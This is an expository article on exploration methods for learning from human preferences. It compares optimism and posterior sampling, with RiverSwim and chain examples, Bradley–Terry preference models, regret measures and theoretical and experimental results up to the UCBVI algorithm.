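# Posterior Sampling and Optimism as Exploration Methods for Learning from Human Preferences

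## Learning a policy from comparisons between trajectories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In the classical form, the reward is a number that the designer defines and the learner receives at every step. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares two examples of the learner's behaviour and picks the better one. From many such choices, the learner has to work out what the person values and how to achieve it.

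Learning from comparisons is attractive because people often find it easier to compare trajectories than to score them. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) points out that a small change in a hand-written reward function can produce very different behaviour, so robot designers spend a great deal of effort getting the function right. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) gives the example of text generation, where nobody can sensibly rate each word fragment that a language model emits, but most people can read two passages and say which they prefer.

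Learning from comparisons requires choosing which two behaviours to show the person. Two general rules for making this choice are optimism and posterior sampling. Under optimism, the learner acts on the most favourable model of the world that is consistent with the data. Under posterior sampling, it draws a model at random, according to each model's probability given the data, and acts on that. Both rules require a precise description of the learner's problem.

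### States, policies and planning

The usual description is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward function r(s, a) measures how good each action is in each state. Each episode lasts H steps, after which the learner starts again. The record of an episode, τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H), is called a trajectory. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment of text, and the trajectory is usually one whole response.

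RiverSwim is a small example that researchers have used for nearly two decades. Strehl and Littman (2008) describe six states in a row and two actions, swimming left and swimming right. Swimming left goes with the current and always succeeds, while swimming right goes against it and usually fails. The swimmer starts at or near the left end, which gives a small reward, and the right end gives a large one. Strehl and Littman set these rewards to 5 and 10,000; Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, use 0.005 and 1. In the 2025 version, swimming right moves the swimmer one position right with probability 35%, leaves the swimmer in place with probability 60%, and moves the swimmer one position left with probability 5%. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) still includes RiverSwim among its standard tests of hard exploration.

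A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and the rule may also depend on how many steps remain. The value of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average. From state s at step h it is

$$V^{\pi}_h(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=h}^{H} r(s_j, a_j) \;\middle|\; s_h = s\right],$$

and V^π without a subscript means the value from the start of the episode. The best achievable value is V*.

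Planning means computing the best policy when the transitions and rewards are given. Trying every policy is hopeless even here: with six states, two actions and 20 steps there are 2¹²⁰ of them. Dynamic programming avoids the search by working backwards from the end of the episode. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so V*_{H+1} = 0 everywhere, and for each earlier step

$$V^{*}_h(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}_{h+1}(s') \right].$$

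For RiverSwim this takes 240 small calculations instead of 2¹²⁰ large ones.

A few state values show how the method works. In this example, the states are numbered 1 to 6 from the left, a left stroke in state 1 earns 0.005, and a right stroke in state 6 earns 1. With one stroke remaining, state 6 is worth 1, state 1 is worth 0.005, and the others are worth 0. With two remaining, a swimmer in state 5 has a 35% chance of reaching state 6 with the next stroke, so state 5 is worth 0.35. With three remaining, state 4 is worth 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225.

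In state 3 with three strokes left, the swimmer can't reach the far reward, so the best plan is to drift back to the left bank and collect 0.005. With four strokes left, it is better to swim right, which is worth about 0.046, than left, which is worth only 0.01. The policy therefore has to depend on the time remaining as well as the position. Over a long episode, swimming right earns much more reward, since one visit to the far reward is worth 200 strokes at the near one.

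All of this assumes that the learner knows P and r, but it starts out knowing neither. It can learn the transitions by observing which states its actions lead to. The rewards are harder to learn because, in the preference setting, the learner never observes the reward for a step.

### Two trajectories and one bit

In round t the learner picks two policies, π_t¹ and π_t², and runs each for one episode. A person compares the two trajectories and returns one bit, 1 if they prefer the first and 0 if they prefer the second. The learner adds the pair and the bit to its data, revises its estimates and picks the next two policies. It receives no score, no explanation and no indication of which of the H steps made the difference.

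Papers differ in what they compare and when they request a comparison. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026), one of the two trajectories always comes from a fixed reference policy. *UBP2* (2026) uses comparisons between segments of trajectories. Wu and Sun let the learner run both policies and then skip the comparison query when it can already predict the answer with fair confidence.

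To learn anything from the bits, the learner needs an assumption about how they arise. The common one has two parts. First, the person's satisfaction with a trajectory is the sum of the rewards along it, r(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H). Second, the chance that the person picks τ¹ over τ² depends only on the difference between the two sums. The function that turns this difference into a probability is the link function. The most common choice is the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry model:

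$$\Pr(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{r(\tau^1)}}{e^{r(\tau^1)} + e^{r(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau^1) - r(\tau^2))}}.$$

When the two totals are equal, the probability is 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.731, so the person picks the worse trajectory a little more than one time in four. A gap of 5 gives 0.993, so the person makes that mistake about once in 150 comparisons.

These figures depend on the units of reward. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) divides the gap by a "temperature" c before applying the curve. In its RiverSwim experiments, c ranges from 0.001, where the judge almost never errs, to 10, where the gap of 5 gives a probability of only 0.62.

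The first part of the assumption is easier to doubt. A passenger who forgives one late braking may not forgive a second, in which case their judgment of the whole drive is not a sum over its moments. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore drop the sum and let the score depend on known features of the entire trajectory. The best policy may then need to depend on everything that has happened in the episode, and the simple backward calculation is no longer enough. Both versions assume that a hidden score exists and that people tend to choose the trajectory with the higher score, with some noise.

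### Why the learner has to explore

Learning can fail if the agent simply estimates the rewards from the comparisons so far, plans for that estimate, and shows the person the result, without separately choosing what to compare. RiverSwim is an example.

Suppose the learner starts in state 1 with 20-step episodes, and its early trajectories all stay near the left bank. A trajectory with 20 left strokes totals 0.10, and one that collects nothing totals 0. The Bradley–Terry model gives the first only a 52.5% chance of winning, but over enough comparisons the learner concludes that swimming left is good. It then plans using this estimate, and both of its policies always swim left. Left strokes never fail, so the two trajectories are identical and every further label is random. More comparisons would never show the learner that there is anything upstream, and nothing in the data would look wrong.

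The traditional remedy, taking occasional random actions, hardly helps here. A swimmer who chooses each stroke by coin flip gains a position with probability 17.5% and loses one with probability 52.5%. Starting from state 2, this swimmer reaches state 6 before falling back to state 1 about once in 121 attempts. A swimmer who goes left by default and picks a random stroke one time in ten succeeds about once in nine million attempts, while one who goes right at every stroke succeeds 86% of the time. The learner therefore needs a whole sequence of deliberate strokes in one direction, which requires a policy chosen to find something out. Strehl and Littman report the same difficulty in experiments, where a simple learner that relied on occasional random actions failed to learn RiverSwim quickly.

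A greedy learner does well in some settings. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee for one that acts on its current estimate. In that paper's setting, however, each episode consists of a single response, the other response in the pair comes from a fixed reference policy, and the objective penalises the learner for straying far from that reference. The reference policy provides variety that the learner would otherwise have to create, though it would provide none in RiverSwim if it stayed near the left bank.

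Exploration also has to use few human labels, because they are scarce. Wu and Sun cite InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022 with about 30,000 instances of human feedback, whereas GPT-3, the model it was built on, was trained on internet-scale text. This disparity explains why much of the theory measures how many questions people must answer as well as how many mistakes the algorithm makes. The scarcity of labels is also a reason to avoid comparing similar trajectories. Wu and Sun note that two trajectories drawn from the same policy become more similar as that policy becomes more deterministic, so their algorithm compares a trajectory from the newest policy with one from the previous round's policy.

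### Measuring how well the learner does

The standard measure is regret, the reward the learner gives up compared with always following the best policy. Cumulative regret adds this loss over all T rounds, and because each round runs two policies, both count:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( 2V^{*} - V^{\pi^1_t} - V^{\pi^2_t} \right).$$

The learner stuck at the left bank loses 2(V* − 0.10) in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to T. The regret of a learner that improves grows more slowly than T. Many guarantees have the form √T, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the total loss is about ten times as large and the average loss per round is about a tenth as large.

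Conventions differ between papers, which makes their results hard to compare. Pacchiano and colleagues divide the sum by two. Novoseller and colleagues use T for the number of individual steps, so their sum has T/(2H) rounds. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* counts only one of the two policies, which is an easier target because the second policy can be arbitrarily bad without adding to the sum.

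Simple regret ignores everything that happened along the way and asks about the single policy π̂ that the learner outputs at the end:

$$\mathrm{SimpleRegret}_T = V^{*} - V^{\hat{\pi}}.$$

A learner with low cumulative regret can also output a good policy. If it picks one of its 2T policies uniformly at random, its expected simple regret is its expected cumulative regret divided by 2T. Low simple regret does not imply low cumulative regret, however, because a learner may play poor but informative policies in every round and still output an excellent one.

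Either measure needs one more choice, because regret depends on which decision process M the learner happens to face. Bayesian regret averages over problems drawn from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the learner believes before seeing any data:

$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}_T = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \text{prior}}\left[\mathrm{Regret}_T(M)\right].$$

Worst-case regret, which many papers call frequentist regret, takes the hardest problem in a given class 𝓜:

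$$\mathrm{WorstRegret}_T = \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{Regret}_T(M).$$

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, consider average regret under the prior a natural measure but acknowledge that worst-case bounds are more common. Worst-case regret can be much higher than the average. If RiverSwim has a prior probability of 1%, a learner can have an average regret of 100 and a regret of 10,000 on RiverSwim, provided its regret is close to zero on all other problems. A worst-case bound of 100 would rule this out. A worst-case bound also limits the average regret under any prior on the same class of problems, whereas a Bayesian bound gives only a weak guarantee for a problem with low prior probability.

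The choice between cumulative and simple regret depends on whether the trajectories run during learning affect anyone. Novoseller and colleagues consider adaptive experiments and robots that work with people, where running a trajectory is as burdensome as asking about it. Someone has to experience both policies in every round, so cumulative regret is the right measure. Much other work on learning from preferences assumes a simulator in which the learner can practise easily between questions. A bad trajectory in a simulator hurts no one, so it makes sense to aim for low simple regret with as few labels as possible.

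When paid annotators compare a language model's responses before release, only the final policy matters. But if users of a live product make the comparisons, the quality of the responses matters too, because each user has to read both, including the one chosen only for exploration.

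## How optimism and posterior sampling choose what to try

Researchers first developed optimism and posterior sampling for learners that receive a numerical reward at every step, and both are easiest to define in that setting. There, the learner runs one policy per episode instead of two, so its regret in episode k is V* − V^{π_k}. When the episode starts, it has a record of the states it has visited, the actions it took there, and the resulting rewards and next states. Many different models could have produced that record.

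Here, M* is the true, unknown model, V^π_M is the value of policy π in model M, and V*_M is the value of the best policy for M.

### Optimism

An optimistic learner repeats four steps in every episode k:

1. Build a confidence set 𝓜_k from the record, large enough to contain M* with high probability.
2. Search over policies and models together for the highest value:

$$(\pi_k, \tilde{M}_k) \in \arg\max_{\pi,\; M \in \mathcal{M}_k} V^{\pi}_{M}.$$

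3. Follow π_k for all H steps.
4. Add the new observations to the record.

A well-known example is UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010. Osband and colleagues analyse a confidence set of the same kind. It contains every model whose next-state probabilities and mean reward, for each state and action, lie within a margin of the observed frequencies and average reward. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that state, so four times as many tries roughly halve it.

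In RiverSwim, suppose a learner knows that the left bank gives little reward but has never reached the right end. Its set still contains models in which swimming right usually succeeds and the right end gives the maximum reward. The best policy for the most favourable of these models is to swim right at every stroke, which random actions almost never do for long. If the learner then receives less reward than the model predicted, the new observations shrink the set and lower the highest reward that its models predict.

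### Posterior sampling

Thompson proposed posterior sampling in 1933 for allocating patients between two treatments, and Strens adapted it to Markov decision processes in 2000. The learner starts with a prior over models and repeats these steps:

1. Update the posterior from the record.
2. Draw a single model M_k from it.
3. Plan for that model as if it were true:

$$\pi_k \in \arg\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{M_k}.$$

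4. Follow π_k for all H steps and add the new observations to the record.

The probability that the learner runs a given policy therefore equals the posterior probability that this policy is the best one, leaving ties aside.

The posterior is easy to maintain for a small problem. Osband and colleagues use a Dirichlet distribution for the transitions, which means keeping a count for each possible next state and adding one whenever that state occurs. In RiverSwim, their prior gives each of the six states a count of 1/6. Suppose that 20 right strokes from state 2 move the swimmer forward 7 times, leave it in place 12 times and carry it back once. The posterior probability of moving forward then has a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the model sampled for one episode might use 0.25 and the next 0.42. The draws vary far more for states the swimmer has never visited, and some of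 them make the trip upstream look worthwhile.

The learner must keep the same model for the whole episode. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) show why in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, using a chain of states that extends N steps to either side of the start. One end pays a reward, and the learner knows everything except which end it is. A learner that draws one model per episode walks straight to one end and knows where the reward is after a single episode. If it draws a new model at every step, it changes direction at random and needs about 2^N episodes to reach the reward, which is over a million when N is 20.

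The two algorithms also differ in what the designer must specify and how hard the planning step is. Posterior sampling needs a complete probabilistic model, including a prior, but its planning step is the same as for a known model. Optimism can work without a prior, but the designer has to construct the confidence set, and searching jointly over policies and models can be much harder than planning for a known model. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives the example of a linear program, where the learner picks the best point in a region bounded by linear constraints. With a sampled model, the learner still solves an ordinary linear program, but maximising the natural optimistic score over the same region is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

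### An example with two options

The rules differ even when there are no states and the learner only chooses between two options. Suppose the learner's posterior for average reward is normal for both options, with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.05 for option A, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 for option B. B looks worse, but the learner knows much less about it.

An optimistic learner might score each option at its mean plus two standard deviations. A then scores 0.7 and B scores 0.9, so the learner picks B every time it faces this posterior. Posterior sampling draws one number for each option and picks the option with the larger number. The difference B − A has mean −0.1 and standard deviation √(0.05² + 0.2²) = 0.206, so it is positive, and the learner picks B, 31% of the time.

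To see how the choices change, suppose that each trial's reward varies around the option's true average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, give the standard updates for this case. With noise variance τ², a reward R changes the mean μ and variance σ² of the option the learner tried to

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + R/\tau^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/\tau^2}.$$

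The table applies these updates to B and leaves A as it was, with an optimistic score of 0.70.

| Trials of B | Their average reward | Mean of B | Standard deviation of B | Optimistic score of B | Optimism picks | Posterior sampling picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | B | 31% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.78 | B | 25% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.70 | either | 19% |
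| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.68 | A | 16% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | A | 8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.93 | B | 63% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.92 | B | 91% |

If B keeps yielding about 0.5, an optimistic learner switches abruptly to A after the fourth trial, while one using posterior sampling gradually chooses A more often. The optimistic learner may return to B, because trying A lowers A's score too. After ten trials of A that average 0.6, A's score falls just below B's 0.68 and the learner tries B again. Once 15 trials of B have averaged 0.5, B's score is 0.60. A's score stays above that as long as A keeps averaging 0.6, so the learner never returns to B.

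Practical versions avoid ruling out an option permanently. The usual upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm scores an option at its average reward plus a bonus proportional to √(log t / N), where t is the number of trials so far and N is the number of those trials that used the option. The logarithm makes an option's bonus grow slowly until the learner tries it again.

The size of the bonus strongly affects what an optimistic learner tries. In this example, the learner would start with A instead of B if the bonus were less than two-thirds of a standard deviation. Posterior sampling has no bonus to set, but the prior and the assumed noise affect its choices in a similar way.

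### Other ways to choose

A greedy learner picks A because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, despite the 31% chance that B is better. If A keeps yielding about 0.6, the learner never learns whether B is better. Epsilon-greedy, a form of random dithering, takes the greedy option most of the time and a uniformly random one with probability ε. With ε = 0.1, it would pick B 5% of the time, even after a thousand trials had shown B to be worse, because its random choices don't depend on earlier results.

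Russo and colleagues illustrate the waste with three options. The learner has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third five times, with two successes. Epsilon-greedy divides its random trials equally among the options, so the second gets as many as the third, even though the second has almost no chance of being the best. Posterior sampling picks the first, second and third options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

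Both optimism and posterior sampling try only options that might be the best. This is a weakness when the most informative option is one the learner already knows to be poor. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that weighs cost against information explicitly. At each round it chooses the probabilities p of picking each option so as to minimise

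$$\frac{\Delta(p)^2}{g(p)},$$

where Δ(p) is the regret the learner expects in this round and g(p) is the expected information gain. The gain is the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior over which option is best, where entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. The squared regret makes an expensive choice acceptable only if it teaches a lot.

In one of their examples, exactly one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing. An additional option gives at most 1/2, but the exact amount reveals which option gives 1. Optimism and posterior sampling never pick this additional option because it can't be the best. They try the others one at a time, and with K = 100 they lose an average of 49.5 in reward before finding the best one. Information-directed sampling picks the revealing option once, loses less than 1, and chooses correctly from then on.

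Posterior sampling can also explore too much. Qu and colleagues consider one option with mean 1 and variance 100 and another with mean −1 and variance 0.01. The first option has the higher expected reward, and the learner would learn more from trying it. Optimism picks it immediately. Posterior sampling picks the second option 42% of the time, because that is the probability that the second option is better, even though the learner would learn almost nothing from it.

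Qu and colleagues measured this loss in simulations with two options that either succeed or fail. They compared posterior sampling with a policy optimised by dynamic programming to minimise the sum of squared expected regrets. After 20 rounds, the optimised policy had about 30% less cumulative regret than posterior sampling, and information-directed sampling nearly matched the optimised policy. Information-directed sampling can require a lot of computation when there are many options, because the learner has to estimate the information gain from each choice.

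### Stochastic optimism and randomised exploration

Posterior sampling explores without any explicit bonus, and a weaker notion of optimism helps to explain why. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, call a random quantity X stochastically optimistic for another quantity Y if

$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)] \quad \text{for every convex, increasing function } u.$$

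Taking u(x) = x shows that X must have at least as high an average as Y. Taking u(x) = max(x − c, 0) shows that X must also exceed every threshold c by at least as much on average, counting any shortfall as zero. More spread helps X meet this second condition. For example, a normal variable with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 exceeds 0.6 by 0.040 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average excess is only 0.008, so the wider variable is stochastically optimistic for the narrower one, but not the reverse.

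The definition compares the value a learner expects from its chosen policy with the best value it could truly achieve. In the two-option example, the greedy learner expects 0.60, but the better of the two options is worth 0.64 on average under the posterior because B might be better. The greedy learner therefore underestimates what it could achieve. The optimistic learner expects 0.90. In posterior sampling, the larger of the two sampled values averages exactly 0.64 and has the same distribution as the true best value, so posterior sampling satisfies the definition with equality.

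Randomised exploration builds on this idea without requiring a true prior. The learner adds random noise to its estimates before planning, and the designer makes the noise wide enough for the resulting values to be stochastically optimistic. One example is Osband and Van Roy's Gaussian PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning). It works backwards through the episode as in dynamic programming, but adds normal noise to the estimated value of each action. After n visits, the noise has variance (H + 1)²/max(n − 2, 1). In 20-step RiverSwim, the standard deviation is 21 at first and 2.1 after 102 visits.

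*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) develops the same approach for larger problems by drawing value functions from a proxy for the posterior. Russo and colleagues describe another method, which adds noise to each past reward and to the prior's estimate, then fits a model to the result. For a linear model with normal noise and a fixed sequence of actions, the fitted model is an exact posterior draw. With a neural network the draw is approximate, but an ensemble of 30 networks trained this way performed very well in their simulations.

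### The factor-of-two theorem

Osband and Van Roy use the link with optimism to transfer guarantees from one rule to the other. Their theorem starts from the standard proof for optimistic algorithms. Let Ṽ_k be the value that the optimistic learner expects in episode k. The regret of the episode splits into two parts:

$$V^{*}_{M^*} - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*} = \underbrace{\left(V^{*}_{M^*} - \tilde{V}_k\right)}_{\text{underestimate of the best value}} + \underbrace{\left(\tilde{V}_k - V^{\pi_k}_{M^*}\right)}_{\text{overestimate of the chosen policy}}.$$

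If the confidence set contains M*, then Ṽ_k is at least the best true value, so the underestimate is zero or negative. This leaves only the overestimate, which concerns a policy that the learner runs, so every large overestimate produces data that help correct it.

A counting argument then bounds the total error. Suppose the error at the j-th try of an action in a state is at most c/√j. Then n tries contribute at most 2c√n. With S states and A actions, the total over T steps is largest when the steps are spread evenly over the SA state–action pairs, so it is at most 2c√(SAT). The full proof yields a bound f(S, A, H, T, δ) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where T counts individual steps.

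For posterior sampling, the key fact is that M* and M_k have the same distribution given the data. If the prior is correct, the posterior describes exactly how likely each model is to be the true one, and the learner draws M_k from that same posterior. Two consequences follow:

- The best value in the sampled model equals the best value in the true model on average. The underestimate is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but its expected value is zero.
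- A confidence set that depends only on the data contains M_k with the same probability as it contains M*. Both models therefore lie in all the sets with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

What remains is the difference between the chosen policy's value in M_k and its value in M*. Both models are in the confidence set, so the proof compares each of these values with the optimistic value. The optimistic argument bounds each comparison by f in total, which is where the factor of two comes from. With δ = 1/T, the chance that a model falls outside the sets is at most 2/T. The regret can't exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so this case adds at most 2:

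$$\mathrm{BayesRegret}_T(\text{posterior sampling}) \le 2 f(S, A, H, T, 1/T) + 2.$$

The equality of distributions would hold for any feedback that the learner models correctly, not just numerical rewards. The counting argument depends on numerical rewards because it assumes that trying an action reduces the learner's error about that action.

Osband and colleagues proved the result for UCRL2 in 2013, and the 2017 theorem extends it to any optimistic algorithm with a proof of this form. For posterior sampling, the confidence sets appear only in the proof, so the algorithm satisfies the best bound that any such sets can give, including sets that nobody has designed yet or that would take too much computation to use. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since proved that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling grows at the best possible leading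 rate under any prior.

However, the theorem compares bounds, which can be far above a learner's actual regret. For a choice among K options over T trials, with rewards between 0 and 1, Russo and Van Roy's 2013 paper proves that posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of at most 2 min(K, T) + 4√(KT(2 + 6 log T)). With two options and 10,000 trials, this bound is about 4,300. If the options pay 0.6 and 0.5 on average, even a learner that always picks the worse one has an expected regret of only 1,000. Practical confidence sets are often loose as well, so an optimistic algorithm's bound may also be a poor guide to its actual regret.

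The factor of two also doesn't determine which rule does better on a given problem. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 10 of 50 items and learns from users' clicks. Posterior sampling had a cumulative regret of 183, compared with 711 for a standard UCB algorithm. After they tuned the UCB bonus on the same problem, cutting it to a tenth of its usual size, UCB's regret fell to 160.

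The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior, and only if the learner uses the correct prior. Russo and Van Roy's 2013 paper bounds the effect of a mistaken prior. If no set of problems is more than ten times as likely in reality as the learner assumes, the learner's Bayesian regret is at most ten times what it would be if the assumed prior were correct. There is no such bound when the prior gives zero probability to problems that do occur. In RiverSwim, a learner whose prior rules out a large reward upstream never samples a model that contains one, so it has no reason to swim far enough upstream to find it.

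## Why posterior sampling often learns faster from numerical rewards

The factor-of-two theorem only shows that posterior sampling's average regret can't greatly exceed an optimistic algorithm's guarantee. In experiments, posterior sampling often did far better than optimistic algorithms. In 2017, Osband and Van Roy attributed this difference to the confidence sets rather than to optimism itself. The sets that a computer can search quickly contain models that are far too favourable to be plausible. An optimistic learner always acts on the most favourable model in the set, whereas posterior sampling rarely draws such an implausible one.

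### Separate margins for every state and action

UCRL2's separate margins for each state–action pair make planning easy. Raising a reward never lowers a policy's value, so the most favourable model has every reward at the top of its margin. Dynamic programming can then pick the most favourable transition probabilities for one pair at a time. But the resulting model is too favourable about every pair at once.

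Suppose an action leads to one of 100 next states with equal probability, and the learner's estimate of the reward in each has a standard error of 0.2. If an optimistic learner adds one standard error to every estimate, it expects an average reward 0.2 too high. But some estimates are too high and others too low, so their errors mostly cancel, and the average is typically off by only 0.2/√100 = 0.02. Posterior sampling draws the 100 rewards independently, so the errors in its draws mostly cancel too.

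This affects behaviour when the learner has another action available. Suppose the estimates for this action average 0.5 and a second action always pays 0.6. The optimistic learner values the first action at 0.7 and keeps choosing it until the margin added to the average has halved from 0.2 to 0.1, which takes four times as much data. Under posterior sampling, the sampled average exceeds 0.6 only about once in 3.5 million draws, so the learner switches to the second action almost immediately.

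Osband and Van Roy describe the problem geometrically. Separate margins form a rectangle, or a box when there are more than two unknowns, while the likely values form an ellipse inside it. The optimistic model is at a corner of the box, where every error is largest at once. With S next states, the corner overstates the average by a factor of about √S, which is 10 in the example.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 episodes of data from a problem with a single random transition to one of 2N states, where the reward is either 0 or 1 and averages 1/2. A plain average of 1,000 such rewards has a standard error of 0.016. As N grew, UCRL2's estimates became far too high, even given the true transition probabilities, while posterior sampling's values stayed stable. UCRL2's inflated estimates led to high regret in a second version, where the learner could choose between this action and one with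 an average reward of 0.6.

### Excess that builds up over an episode

Independent errors also partly cancel across time steps. If each of 25 steps has an independent error of about 0.2, the typical error of the total is only 0.2 × √25 = 1, but an optimistic learner that adds 0.2 at every step overestimates the total by 5. When each step also averages over 100 next states, as in the earlier example, the typical error of the total falls to 0.1, and the overestimate is 50 times as large.

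Margins shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so correcting a margin that is 50 times too wide takes 2,500 times as much data, which is the product of the 100 states and the 25 steps.

Extreme totals are even less likely in real episodes than this calculation suggests. If the swimmer in RiverSwim drifts so far back that no reward is within reach, the rest of the episode can't get any worse. Adding a worst-case margin at every step counts the same loss repeatedly.

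### The difficulty of searching a tighter set

An obvious remedy is to replace the box with an ellipsoid, but this can make planning much harder. The clearest case is the linear bandit, a problem with a single decision. Each option is a list of D numbers x, and its average reward is x·θ, where θ is a list of D unknown coefficients. If the confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, the optimistic score of an option is

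$$x^\top \hat{\theta} + \rho \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma\, x},$$

where Σ describes the uncertainty in the estimate and ρ sets the size of the ellipsoid. The square root makes this score a convex function, so its highest value over a region with flat sides lies at a corner. A method that moves from corner to corner, always uphill, can stop at the wrong one, and a cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners. This is why optimism is NP-hard in the linear problem mentioned earlier.

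Osband and Van Roy conclude that optimistic algorithms for linear bandits must use rectangular confidence sets to run quickly, which increases their regret by a factor of √D. Posterior sampling avoids this tradeoff. Osband and Van Roy suspected that the same tradeoff exists in Markov decision processes, but the hardness result covers only single decisions, and they left the question open for problems with a sequence of decisions.

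### The chain experiment

Osband and Van Roy then tested how learning time grows with the size of the problem. They used a chain of N states, with N steps per episode. The learner starts at the left end and can move left or right. Moving right at every step is the best policy, and every other policy has an expected reward of zero. An inefficient explorer needs on the order of 2^N episodes, or about 10³⁰ for the longest chain.

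They ran UCRL2, Gaussian PSRL and posterior sampling on chains of length 2 to 100, with ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes per run. They defined learning time as the number of episodes until average regret per episode fell to 0.1.

The regret bounds give an estimate of how this time grows with the chain's length, N. UCRL2's bound is proportional to HS√(AT), ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of individual steps. After K episodes T = KH, so the average regret falls to 0.1 when K is roughly 100H³S²A. Since the chain has H = S = N, K grows as N⁵. For Gaussian PSRL, the bound is H√(SAT) and K grows as N⁴. At the rate Osband and Van Roy conjectured for posterior sampling, √(HSAT), K grows as N³. Making the chain ten times as long should therefore multiply the learning time by 100,000 for UCRL2, by 10,000 for Gaussian PSRL and by 1,000 for posterior sampling at the conjectured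 rate.

The measured exponents matched these predictions almost exactly. Posterior sampling was many orders of magnitude faster than UCRL2 even on fairly short chains, and it found the best policy with every seed at every length. Gaussian PSRL did too, but more slowly, which suggests that randomness alone doesn't explain posterior sampling's advantage. Gaussian PSRL's noise is independent at every step and sized for the worst case, whereas posterior sampling computes all its values from one consistent model.

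The match is good evidence about how the algorithms scale, but the length of the chain sets both S and H, so the exponents don't separate the excess across states from the excess across steps. The chain is also unusually hard compared with typical draws from the learner's priors, so the Bayesian bounds didn't guarantee these results.

Osband and Van Roy also compared the algorithms' theoretical learning times, the number of steps until the average Bayesian regret per step is at most ε. They included two earlier optimistic algorithms, delayed Q-learning and MORMAX, whose learning times grow only in proportion to S. The last column of the table gives each formula's value for S = H = 10, A = 2 and ε = 0.1. Because the formulas leave out constants and logarithms, only the ratios between these values are meaningful.

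| Algorithm | Learning time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | H⁹SA/ε⁴ | 200 trillion |
| MORMAX | H⁷SA/ε² | 20 billion |
| UCRL2 | H²S²A/ε² | 2 million |
| Posterior sampling | H²SA/ε² | 200,000 |

The bounds for Delayed Q-learning and MORMAX avoid one factor of S but have much higher powers of H. So in 2017, no practical optimistic algorithm in this comparison scaled well with both S and H.

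Overly wide margins do not fully explain UCRL2's slow learning. When Osband and Van Roy multiplied the confidence sets of several algorithms by factors between 0.01 and 1, smaller sets sometimes helped, but learning time still grew with chain length at the same rate, and with the smallest sets some runs never found the best policy. On the simulated recommendation website, by contrast, tuning the bonus was enough for UCB to beat posterior sampling. That problem had no states or time steps over which an excess could build up.

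### Bounding the value instead of the model

An answer to the open question came the same year, from a group that included Osband. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCBVI, short for upper confidence bound value iteration. It is optimistic, but it never searches a set of models. It plans with the observed transition frequencies P̂ and adds a bonus b to the value of each action:

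$$Q_h(s,a) = \min\left\{ H,\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s') + b_h(s,a) \right\}.$$

UCBVI never raises an estimate from one episode to the next. It plans by ordinary dynamic programming with one extra term, so it takes about as much computation as planning for a known model. *Model-free Posterior Sampling via Learning Rate Randomization* (2023) lists the same growth in computing time and memory for UCBVI as for posterior sampling.

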